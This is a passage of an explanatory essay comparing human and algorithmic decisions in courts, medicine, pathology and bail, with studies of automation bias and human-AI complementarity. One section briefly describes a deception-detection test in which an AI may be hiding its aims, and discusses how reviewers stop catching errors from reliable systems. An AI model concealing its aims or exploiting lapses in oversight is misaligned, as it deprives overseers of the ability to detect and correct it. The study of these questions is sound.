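In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a more ordinary case, a lawsuit over a car accident. The accident happened in one state, but both parties lived in another, and only one of the two states capped damages, so the judges had to work out which state's law applied.

To decide which state's law applies to an accident, some American courts follow a rule and apply the law of the place where it happened. Others follow a standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Under the rule, a judge needs to know only where the accident happened, but under the standard the judge must decide how much each connection counts, and so partly decide what is relevant in that case. When the question is how much one resident of a state owes another,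 their shared home state usually counts for more than the place of the accident.

Klerman and Spamann placed the court in either Wyoming or South Dakota, and the accident in either Kansas or Nebraska, with the other as the home state. This gave four versions of the test. They also varied which party attracted more sympathy.

| Test | Accident happened in | Both parties lived in | Law that applies | Correct award |
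|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | State with a cap | State without a cap | Accident state | Capped |
| Rule | State without a cap | State with a cap | Accident state | Full |
| Standard | State with a cap | State without a cap | Home state | Full |
| Standard | State without a cap | State with a cap | Home state | Capped |

The researchers found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did. They found no effect of sympathy. This makes it less certain that the result of the war crimes experiment holds for judges in general. Sympathy may matter more when someone's liberty is at stake than when two drivers dispute damages, or the war crimes experiment, which was smaller, may have exaggerated the influence of sympathy.

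In 2026 Posner and Saran gave the accident case to a newer model, GPT-5. It reached the legally correct result in every run, while the judges had done so 52% of the time.

A judge who tossed a coin would have been right about half the time, but so would a judge who followed a fixed habit, so the figure does not mean that the judges were guessing. According to the table, a judge who always awarded full compensation would be right in two of the four versions, and so would a judge who always applied the law of the accident state. There are signs of both habits. Klerman and Spamann (2021), in an earlier version of their paper, reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. Spamann and Klerman (2023) added that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to choose the law of the accident state.

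"Correct" also means something different under each test. A judge who applies the wrong state's law under the rule has made a plain mistake, but a judge who gives unusual weight to the place of the accident under the standard has still applied it, though perhaps badly. Combining results from both tests in one percentage may therefore make the judges look more careless than they were. GPT-5's perfect score comes from repeated runs on a few versions of one case. It shows that the model could apply both tests reliably here, which the judges did not, but a lawsuit with disputed facts or conflicting precedents would be harder.

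### Error or justified departure

In a passage that the University of Chicago Law School reproduced, *Washington Post* columnist Jason Willick wrote that the 2025 experiment shows either the "manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom". Posner and Saran think the choice between these readings may depend less on progress in AI than on old disagreements about what judges are for. In the lecture, Posner pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked whether his listeners would want them to be judges.

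Students may be unsuitable for reasons such as inexperience with witnesses or with the consequences of a ruling, but their rigidity doesn't necessarily disqualify them. There is also a strong argument for calling the judges' departures errors. If a legislature has capped damages, a plaintiff should not get more because the case happened to go to a generous judge.

One defence of the judges is that lawmakers write rules for typical situations, and judges sometimes see that applying a rule would defeat its purpose. Suppose two neighbours from the same state are in an accident a few metres over the border, on a road they use every day. A judge might reasonably doubt that the other state has any interest in limiting what one neighbour owes the other. The standard exists partly to allow for such doubts. This defence could apply to some of the judges in the accident case, but it works poorly for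 the war crimes appeal, where the defendant's characteristics were legally irrelevant. Judges who thought those characteristics ought to matter could have said so and given a reason for another court to examine, but none did.

Researchers could test the two readings by giving the judges who got the accident case wrong, about 29 of the 61, a short explanation of the correct result and a chance to reconsider. If 25 changed their decision, most of the gap was probably error. If 25 stood by it and explained why, researchers could give them two new cases, one in which their reason applied and one in which it didn't. Judges who were acting on a principle would depart from the rule only in the first case, while those who departed from it in both probably just prefer plaintiffs.

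Consistency alone would not justify the departure, because someone can apply a bad principle consistently. Other lawyers could assess the stated reasons without knowing which party each one helped, which would at least limit the motivated matching seen in the student experiments. They might still disagree about whether a judge should ever put such reasons above a clear rule.

GPT-5 needs a similar test. The accident experiment counts every departure from the law as a mistake, so a model can get full marks without being able to recognise a justified exception. Researchers could keep the rule the same, change the facts until following it served no identifiable purpose, and see whether the model notices, whether it recommends an exception or only points out the problem, and whether it treats the next such case in the same way. GPT-4o's failure to imitate the judges doesn't settle this, because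 the judges were responding to sympathy, and ignoring sympathy is different from ignoring a good reason.

Posner expects judges to use AI more and more but doubts that it will replace them, partly because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. That worry is fair, but the judges in the war crimes experiment also gave reasons that left out what apparently influenced them, so it doesn't clearly favour people. His stronger point is that human judges work within a system of higher and lower courts and respond to political and social pressure, which would be hard to reproduce with a model. For a case that could go either way, Posner said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." That preference is about who should answer for a choice the law leaves open, not about accuracy, since neither outcome is more correct.

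### Asking a model what a word means

Judges can also use a model for only part of the comparison. In 2024 the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom considered whether an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy and suggested that language models might help courts find the ordinary meaning of such words. Pruss and Allen object to this proposal in *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025).

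They illustrate it with a sign that bans vehicles from a park. To decide whether the ban covers bicycles, a court could ask a model what percentage of the public would call a bicycle a vehicle. Language models represent words as lists of numbers, so the court could instead calculate how close the list for "bicycle" is to the list for "vehicle". Results from both methods correlate with the answers of 2,800 English speakers in a survey. Pruss and Allen accept for the sake of argument that models could predict such answers well, and they mean their objections to hold even then.

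A court that consults a model still has a lot of discretion. Pruss and Allen describe a 2022 case about a US order to wear masks on public transport, which depended on whether masks were a form of "sanitation". The judge found two dictionary senses, cleaning something and keeping it clean, and thought that only the second would cover masks. She chose the first because it was more common in a large collection of texts. Other researchers did their own analysis and reached the opposite conclusion. A judge who uses a model similarly has to choose which word to ask about and how much context to give.

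Newsom replies that models are probably harder to manipulate than dictionaries, at least if judges document what they did. A court could go further and fix its questions before seeing any answers. This would make it harder to keep rewording a question until the answer is convenient, although somebody would still have to choose the questions.

Pruss and Allen's next objection applies however the court uses the model. They argue that deciding what a legal term covers always involves judgements about what the law should do. Nearly everyone would call an ambulance a vehicle, but a court can't learn from that whether the council meant to keep ambulances away from someone having a heart attack in the park. A distance between words has the same limitation as the similarity metrics discussed earlier, because a measure built from general usage may not suit the purpose of a particular rule. The court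 could also ask the model about the purpose of the ban, and a current model would probably recommend an exception for ambulances and explain why. But the court would then be using the model to help decide what the law ought to require, which is not a factual question about how people use words.

Pruss and Allen also deny that matching public opinion would make rulings more democratic. People who say what "vehicle" means to them have not voted on who may enter the park. A model that predicts their answers has no more authority than they do, although proponents hope it can stand in for the ordinary people who have to obey the law.

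### Finding the missing facts

In all these experiments, somebody else had already collected the facts. Real judges and officials often have to find the facts themselves, and Paar (2026) argues that AI lacks the social skills a judge needs for this. Paar thinks human and machine intelligence differ in kind and that progress will not close the gap. A medical study that Microsoft researchers published in *Science* in October 2026 makes part of that claim hard to defend.

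In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe a simulation they built in which a doctor or an AI system has to decide what to ask. It uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The participant starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the participant asks for it. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one, and the researchers add up the estimated cost of the visits and tests.

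Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play five roles on a panel. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, the second chooses the tests that would best distinguish between them, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth tracks costs, and the fifth checks for mistakes.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. A language model working without the panel treated antibiotic poisoning as the likely cause, ordered expensive brain tests and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered that the patient might have swallowed something on the ward and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The answer was yes, and the panel reached the right diagnosis for $795.

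In the *Science* version, the system diagnosed 83% of the journal's cases correctly. Park (2026) reports in the Korean news outlet iNews24 that general physicians diagnosed 22% correctly without reference materials and 36% when they could use textbooks and internet searches. On cases from US emergency admissions, the system was correct 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

Much of this ability comes from the underlying model rather than the panel. According to Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian news outlet InternetUA, GPT-5 alone got 78.9% of the difficult cases right. The panel added only about four percentage points, though it cut the cost per case by roughly $3,000, from about $8,400. With the newer GPT-5.5, the panel raised accuracy on the difficult cases from 72% to almost 87% but made no difference on the emergency ones. Syzov also notes that hospitals usually send such difficult cases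 to specialists or teams, whom the study did not include. The comparison with generalists may therefore overstate the advantage over a hospital, but it still shows that a model can identify missing facts and request them.

A bank's software could learn of Ana's hospital stay by asking her why she had missed three payments. A human official isn't needed to find a fact when the person concerned knows it and is willing to share it.

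The simulation leaves out much of what makes fact-finding hard, because the Gatekeeper answers accurately from a complete file. A real patient who has drunk hand sanitiser on a ward may deny it, and whether he admits it may depend on who asks and how. Patients also forget things, misunderstand questions and mention an important symptom only as they are leaving. The Gatekeeper also reveals only what the participant asks for, which puts physicians at a disadvantage because they normally learn some things without asking, such as that a patient looks pale or that his daughter seems frightened.

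The file contains what the original doctors discovered and thought worth recording. When a participant requests a test that the file doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper invents a result that fits the rest of the case. This keeps participants from learning which requests are off track, and physicians who checked 508 of the answers concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. But an invented result can't reveal something the original doctors missed, so a participant who asked a better question than they did would get no credit for it.

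The journal's cases also include no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease in a healthy person. They counted only the monetary cost of tests, although real patients also face pain, risk and delay.

Studies of real patients fill some of these gaps. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (April 2026) reported on experiments by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They gave an OpenAI model the cases of patients whom the hospital's emergency department had already treated, and graded its diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. Hospital staff had already gathered the facts of each case, so the experiment tested the model's judgement more than its ability to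 gather information.

Google has tested its conversational system AMIE during real emergency visits while doctors supervised, in a study that Syzov says appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026. Microsoft is now working with Beth Israel on a study in which patients receive their usual care and, if they agree, also talk to MAI-DxO. The researchers plan to compare its recommendations with the doctors'. If they also compare what each patient told the doctor and the system, they could learn whether people are more open with one or the other.

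## Experiments in which people decide with an algorithm's advice

In most of the comparisons so far, people and algorithms worked separately. With decision support, the person also has to judge, case by case, whether to follow the algorithm. The standard experiment measures how well people decide alone, how well the algorithm decides alone, and how well people decide with its advice.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, give two examples from a research team that used the same set-up for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the algorithm 73%, and people with its advice 69%. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the algorithm 73%, and people with its advice 90%.

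The advice helped people in both tasks, but only the bird task showed complementarity, where people with advice do better than either the unaided person or the algorithm. Beating the unaided person is easy when the algorithm is the better of the two. Someone who tossed a coin for each hotel review, copying the algorithm on heads and using their own judgment on tails, would be right 64% of the time without knowing which of its answers to trust. To beat the algorithm as well, people have to follow it on the right cases. If the two make their mistakes independently, at least one of them is right about 88% of the hotel reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27) and 95% of the birds. People in the bird task got most of the way to that maximum. Those reading reviews would have been right more often if they had copied all of the algorithm's answers.

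The easier comparison is still the right one where the law or safety rules out full automation, because the only choice is whether to show the official a score. But an organisation that could automate, and keeps a person to catch the algorithm's mistakes, needs that person to improve on the algorithm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding tasks for a human overseer: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so that the two together outperform either alone. The last is hardest because the overseer must also leave correct outputs unchanged.

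### What the experiments found on average

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 separate results. To compare tasks scored in different ways, they divided each difference in performance by the spread of scores among participants. On this scale, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one. People with an algorithm's advice did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone, person or algorithm, by 0.23.

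Tasks in which people chose between fixed options showed a loss of 0.27, while those in which they created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19. The gain was based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was too large for chance to explain easily.

Whether people or the algorithm performed better alone mattered even more. When people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46, but when the algorithm was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust advice. If so, the results are discouraging for a bank that buys a model because it predicts better than its loan officers and then asks those officers to correct it.

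The test is slightly harsh on the combination of person and algorithm. When the two are equally good, one will score higher by luck in any given experiment, and the combination is compared with that higher score. This could explain a small loss, but is unlikely to explain a loss of half a standard deviation.

These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for the papers, read them and extract the figures. They found 1,955 results in 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone and AI alone. The uncertainty ranges for the old and new shortfalls overlap, so this doesn't show that combinations have become worse, but the shortfall persists with generative AI. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also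 tested the AI alone, so more than nine in ten could not have detected complementarity. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the agents' errors may remain.

### How often people are right when the AI is wrong

A person can correct an algorithm only on cases that the algorithm gets wrong and the person gets right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such cases are. Its 1,886 questions tested expert knowledge, factual accuracy, the reading of long documents and the detection of deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the study used its most frequent answer. Three to five people recruited online answered each question without help.

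On the 952 questions in the main test, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer among people was right 49.9% of the time. The majority was right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right about 78% of the time.

The researchers had no such referee, so they used confidence to choose between answers. In one version, they kept the model's answer unless its confidence was low and the people's was high. The best versions were right 69.3% of the time, or about four more correct answers in 952, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The main obstacle was that the model was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

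The researchers then took 191 questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 questions they kept for testing, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where the model was wrong, an increase that could be due to chance. So people mostly switched to answers the model would have given on its own.

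The 8.9% figure depends on both the participants and the model. The participants were not experts. Specialists would probably have caught more of the model's mistakes, and a stronger model would have made fewer. The figure also varied with the task. In tests of deception, people noticed patterns familiar from everyday fraud and manipulation, while the model was better at detecting technical threats.

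In another version of the experiment, the model broke each question into smaller ones and passed those it was unsure about to people. This helped with long documents but not with detecting deception. When an AI might have been hiding its aims in a conversation about gardening, the model produced questions about gardening. None were about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so people had no chance to use their advantage.

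### Automation bias and anchoring among pathologists

Experts are also vulnerable to bad advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate. In each round they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images. The AI was a working system the researchers had trained on breast cancer images. It was very accurate on about half of these 20 images and made substantial errors on the others.

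The estimate matters because one kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage in a sample that falls short, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. The researchers therefore counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage.

In 67 of the 560 aided judgements, the expert moved their answer across that line to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The researchers use the 38, about 7% of all aided judgements, as their measure of automation bias.

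Yet the experts' estimates became more accurate on average. Their typical distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. The two findings are compatible. Suppose the true figure is 22%, and an expert says 10% alone and 27% with advice. The error has shrunk from 12 points to 5, which a hospital that looked only at average error would count as progress, but the expert now sends off a sample that the test can't use.

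The 7% figure could overstate or understate the risk. No group repeated the task without AI, and experts who judge an image twice often disagree with themselves, so some of the 67 changes might have happened anyway. But the 560 judgements include many in which this kind of error could not occur, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Among the judgements where it could occur, the risk was higher than 7%.

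The same data show anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have seen. The researchers modelled each aided estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's earlier estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the AI's, with a weight of 0.44. The model also includes a constant. Without it, an expert who had said 20% alone and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up near 29%, on the other side of the line.

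Giving advice that much weight is not irrational in itself. For two independent estimates with no tendency to run high or low, the weight on the AI's estimate that gives the smallest squared error is

w = s_e² / (s_e² + s_a²),

where s_e is the typical size of the expert's errors and s_a that of the AI's. If both are usually off by 15 points, the best weight is one half. If the AI is usually off by 30, it is 225 / (225 + 900), or one fifth. A weight of 0.44 would therefore suit an AI about as good as the expert. But this AI was excellent on some images and poor on others, so the experts needed to change the weight from image to image. They did give poor advice less weight, but it still pulled their estimates towards it.

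Under time pressure, the weight experts gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48. The number of harmful changes stayed at 19, but the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 points. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Confidence was a poor safeguard because the experts felt surer of their answers with the AI and relied on it more when they felt sure.

### Fading attention

The pathologists judged 20 images in a round, and the AI was wrong often enough to keep them wary. It is harder to stay alert through a long shift with a system that is nearly always right. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for rare faults beyond about half an hour. She also described it as an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practised its operator is when it fails.

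The control problem is that as a system becomes more reliable, its supervisors start to assume it will be right, check it less, and lose the skill to take over. Human supervision therefore works worst with systems that are good but not quite good enough to run unsupervised.

For example, suppose one system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and its alert reviewers catch 60% of them, so 20 get through. A better system makes 30 errors, but its reviewers have relaxed and catch only 20%, so 24 get through. A third makes 5 errors, and its reviewers catch none. Replacing the first system with the second lets four more errors through, even though the second is more accurate. The third is the safest, but an organisation would be wrong to call its reviewers a safeguard, because they catch no errors.

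AI agents carry out many steps on their own and ask a user to approve some of them, which brings the same problem to office work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe users who approve one request after another until they stop paying attention to what they are approving. The paper recommends that developers build in deliberate interruptions, and that employers rotate reviewers and give them practice in doing the work themselves. It is a position paper, and some of its evidence on agents comes from users' own accounts, but it is consistent with the older research on pilots and plant operators.

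Training does little to keep people's attention from fading. Giving the person a separate part of the decision may work better, because they then have something to do besides watch. A 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may also differ from the rest in other ways. The division of work also has to be sensible, as the questions about gardening show.

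### Deciding first, and asking for explanations

A simple defence against anchoring is to make people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people agree with an AI more often if they see its decision before forming their own.

The first experiment by Xu and colleagues was an extreme form of this remedy. People never saw the model's answers, so they could not anchor on them, and a rule later chose between each person's answer and the model's. Accuracy still rose by only 0.4 percentage points. Deciding first preserves the person's own judgement, but when the two answers differ, a person or a rule still has to pick the right one. It also loses much of the time saved, because the person has to work through every case in full. Its most dependable benefit may be the record of both answers, which a hospital can use to count how often advice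 corrected a wrong judgement and how often it changed a right one to a wrong one, as the pathology researchers did.

Explanations are a popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the algorithm's confidence made a significant difference. The 2026 review links explanations to larger gains over the unaided person, but explanations could also increase those gains merely by persuading people to copy a better adviser more often. An explanation helps people reject wrong advice only if it looks worse when the advice is wrong. In the anchoring experiment, pathologists could see which cells the AI had detected and an explanation based on typical examples, but they still changed 38 correct answers to wrong ones.

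### Choosing which past cases count as similar

Software can also show a doctor earlier patients with similar images and known diagnoses, without suggesting a diagnosis itself. The doctor then makes the comparison, but the software's definition of "similar" determines which cases appear. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, built SMILY, a system that let pathologists change that definition.

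SMILY uses a neural network to turn each tissue image into a list of 128 numbers, with similar lists for images that the network treats as alike. Given a new image, SMILY finds the past images with the closest numbers and displays about 15 at a time, with their diagnoses. The pathologists who helped design it soon found that these images were often not similar in the ways they cared about. It might match two images because both contained a lot of connective tissue, when the diagnosis depended on the shape of one small gland. What mattered to the pathologists also changed as they worked, and one might care about inflammation for a moment and then want to ignore it.

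Cai and colleagues therefore added three tools. The first lets the pathologist crop the image to the gland, so that the search ignores everything outside it. The second lets the pathologist pick a few good results, and the system averages their positions and searches from there. The third is a set of sliders for medical concepts such as "fused glands", which help distinguish one grade of prostate cancer from the next.

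To make a slider, pathologists marked which of a set of images showed the concept. A simple classifier then found the boundary that best separated those images from others, and the direction at right angles to that boundary became the direction of "more fused glands". About 20 marked images were enough for a reasonable result. If q is the position of the new image, V the direction of the concept and s the slider setting, the search starts from

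q′ = q + sV.

In a two-dimensional example, the new image is at (2, 1), one past image is at (2.2, 1), another is at (2, 1.8), and "more fused glands" is the direction (0, 1). The first past image is 0.2 away and the second is 0.8 away, so the first is the closest match. Setting the slider to 0.5 moves the starting point of the search to (2, 1.5). The first image is then about 0.54 away and the second is 0.3 away, so the second becomes the closest match.

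The fairness metrics discussed earlier set a weight for each feature in advance. The slider leaves the distances between images unchanged and moves the point from which the search starts. Cropping goes further, because the search then ignores whatever lies outside the crop. Each tool lets the pathologist change what counts as relevant during a case, whereas a person who overrides a score can only reject the answer. A bank could offer its officers a similar tool. An officer could search for past borrowers like Ana, then shift the search toward people who had recovered from an illness, but only if the bank had recorded illnesses.

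The tools worked as intended. Pathologists rated how strongly the images showed the desired concept on a scale of 1 to 7, without knowing which search had produced them. The average rating was 5.4 with the sliders and 2.6 without. The sliders occasionally gave unexpected results. For example, the slider for fused glands, at its highest setting, sometimes returned harmless connective tissue with small dots that the network classified as similar.

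Twelve other pathologists then diagnosed six prostate images each, three with these tools and three with an ordinary list of similar images. With the tools, they rated the examples they found as more useful (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7), the work as less effort, and the system as more capable (6.0 against 4.7). There was no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy. But with only 72 diagnoses, all of images on which pathologists had previously disagreed, the study could have missed a real improvement or decline. The results therefore don't show whether the pathologists' extra trust in the system was warranted.

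The participants' comments suggest that the tools prompted different kinds of thinking. Pathologists picked examples by intuition, a feeling that "this looks like this". The sliders made them consider which components of an image mattered, which is closer to deliberation. Adjusting a slider was also faster, typically taking 15 seconds, compared with 86 for choosing new examples. But sliders exist only for concepts that somebody has labeled, and participants asked for more sliders. Picking examples doesn't have this limit, because a pathologist can point to a resemblance that has no name.

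People can also misuse the freedom to choose the comparison. The students in the experiments on precedent found earlier cases more similar when the outcome suited them, and a pathologist who already suspects a severe cancer could move a slider until severe cancers fill the screen. SMILY offers some protection because it can group the closest matches by competing diagnosis, which pathologists told the researchers they wanted so they could check what else the image could be. Some participants also moved the sliders back and forth to test whether they or the algorithm had made a mistake.

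A larger trial could establish whether adjustable search improves diagnoses. It would need cases whose correct diagnosis does not depend on pathologists' opinions, including some in which the network's usual matches are misleading, because adjustable search should help most with those. If pathologists changed the search just as much when the usual matches were good, and did worse as a result, the tools would be causing new errors.

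### What people consider fair

Other experiments measure public opinion of such arrangements. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) gave 1,598 people in the United States short descriptions of three official decisions: where police should search people for weapons, which pupils a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about only one way of dividing the work between an official and a computer, and rated from 1 to 7 how fair it was and how accurate they expected its predictions to be.

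| How the decision is made | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Computer's assessment, plus the official's own analysis in every case | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Official alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Usually the computer's assessment alone, with the official's own analysis in some cases | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Computer alone, and nobody can override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

The difference in fairness between the two middle rows could be due to chance, so participants were about as satisfied with an official who usually relied on the computer as with one who did all the work. They rated full automation lowest. Expectations about accuracy explained little of this, because people still rated full automation less fair after the researchers controlled for those expectations.

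In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) found a similar preference for human judges. Participants read about a man who either lost a dispute over a camera, was refused bail or got the maximum sentence. The judge was a person or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. Participants considered the human judge fairer, but the gap narrowed if the algorithm gave the man a hearing or reached its decision in a way he could follow. An algorithm that did so could seem as fair as a human judge who did not. The preference for human judges seemed to depend more on beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than on whether the judge understood the man's point of view.

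Such ratings may help predict whether people will accept official decisions. They are not evidence that human involvement improves judgement, because participants rated descriptions and never saw how the procedures performed. Participants expected an official and a computer together to be the most accurate. The experiments on advice support this when the pair is compared with the official alone, but on average not when it is compared with whichever of the two is more accurate alone. In the robot court study, participants read that a hearing allowed the algorithm to assess the man's credibility and emotions. They could not check this, and would have given the same rating to a system that did it badly.

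## Field studies of courts and child protection agencies that use algorithms

In the experiments on advice, researchers could count mistakes because they knew the right answers. In a court or child protection agency, the decision itself often determines what evidence researchers can get. They can't observe whether a defendant the judge jailed, but the algorithm would have released, would have come back for trial, or whether a child taken into care would have been safe at home.

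### Why overrides are hard to score

Suppose a judge and an algorithm each choose 80 of the same 100 defendants to release. They agree on 70, and 7 of those 70 later miss a court date or are arrested again. The judge also releases 10 people the algorithm would have detained, and 4 of them miss a court date or are arrested, which brings the judge's total to 11. The algorithm would instead have released 10 people the judge sent to jail. Its total would be 7 if all of them had behaved well and 17 if none had. The judge's overrides may therefore have prevented as many as 6 such cases or caused as many as 4.

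In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared 62 bail judges in a large American city with an algorithm. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on what the researchers assumed about the people in jail.

Researchers cannot observe how jailed people would have behaved if released, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the selective label problem. Jailed people may have been more dangerous than released people with the same recorded features, because a judge may have jailed them based on unrecorded information, such as a threat against a witness. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of how released people behave, since they depend on what the police notice as well as on what people do.

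Officials may also pursue aims that the algorithm leaves out, which the review calls the omitted payoff problem. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence despite a high risk score may have underestimated the risk, or she may have accepted it because she considers teenagers less to blame. Researchers can't tell which by counting new offences. Bail is therefore easier to study than sentencing, at least where the law requires bail judges to consider only whether defendants will return to court and avoid new offences.

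### Small effects in practice

In a 2018 study, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York bail cases. In their simulation, it could reduce crime (mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges had released defendants with a 75% risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. Even a model that only imitated the judges did better than they did, probably because it copied their usual practice without their day-to-day variation.

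The simulation let the algorithm make every decision, whereas real judges can ignore it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. A 2019 analysis of 22 observational studies did find lower incarceration where courts used such tools. The odds ratio was 0.63, which would reduce a 50% chance of incarceration to 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the tools may not have caused the difference.

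Better evidence comes from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor points formula that US courts use in bail decisions. The trial randomly assigned whether the judge received the assessment, which gets round the problem of missing outcomes, at least for measuring a change. Suppose judges receive scores for one group of 100 defendants but not for another. About the same number in each group would offend if released, although nobody can observe that number. If 20 released defendants offend in the group without scores and 17 in the group with them, the scores must have led judges to detain three more of the people who would have offended. If judges detained five more people in total, the other two detentions were unnecessary.

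In the actual trial, with a sample of 1,891, neither kind of error changed significantly across gender and race or overall. Judges who received the assessment followed it 70% of the time, but they would presumably have made many of the same decisions without it.

Poor advice may explain why the formula did not noticeably improve decisions in the trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an analysis which found that the formula's recommendations alone would have misclassified more defendants than unaided judges did, and would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily often. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which used preliminary data from the trial, also suggested that the recommendations might be too harsh. A better formula might therefore have improved decisions.

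### Bail judges who improve on the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues had no randomised trial, so they used differences between judges to estimate what the detained defendants would have done if released. In the city they studied, chance largely determines which judge hears the case of someone arrested at a given time and place. The judges therefore see similar defendants on average, but some release many more than others.

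Suppose that among defendants with low risk scores, one judge releases 80%, and 12% of those released get into trouble. Another judge releases 90%, and 13% get into trouble. A straight line through these two points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, so an estimated 14% would get into trouble if the court released everyone with a low score, as the algorithm recommends. The researchers drew such lines through the results of all 62 judges and repeated this for many cut-offs in the risk score.

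They then compared each judge with the algorithm:

Δ = M(judge) − M(algorithm).

M is the share of released defendants who miss a court date or get arrested again. The researchers set the algorithm's cut-off so that it releases the same share of defendants as the judge does. A positive Δ means that the judge's M is higher than the algorithm's, so the judge chose worse than the algorithm would have. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does but prefers to release more of them has a Δ of zero, so leniency alone does not count as poor judgement.

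The data covered 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of the recommendations to detain one. On average, these overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. A more sophisticated algorithm would have done better than 95% of them.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the people the judges released, but would have been an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people they jailed would have committed misconduct. This result is less certain than the comparison with the algorithm, because the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of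 one percentage point. If the true figure were 15.7%, the people in jail would have been nearly as risky as those released.

Performance in the first half of a judge's cases predicted performance in the second half, so the better judges were not just lucky. They had no more experience than the other judges and were no more likely to have a law degree, though they were less likely to be former police officers. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges and gave similar weight to the recorded features.

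The better judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used unrecorded information. The researchers trained models to imitate the judges' decisions from the recorded features alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the others did worse than theirs. In the terms introduced earlier, the unrecorded information (U) outweighed the noise in the better judges' decisions, but not in the others'.

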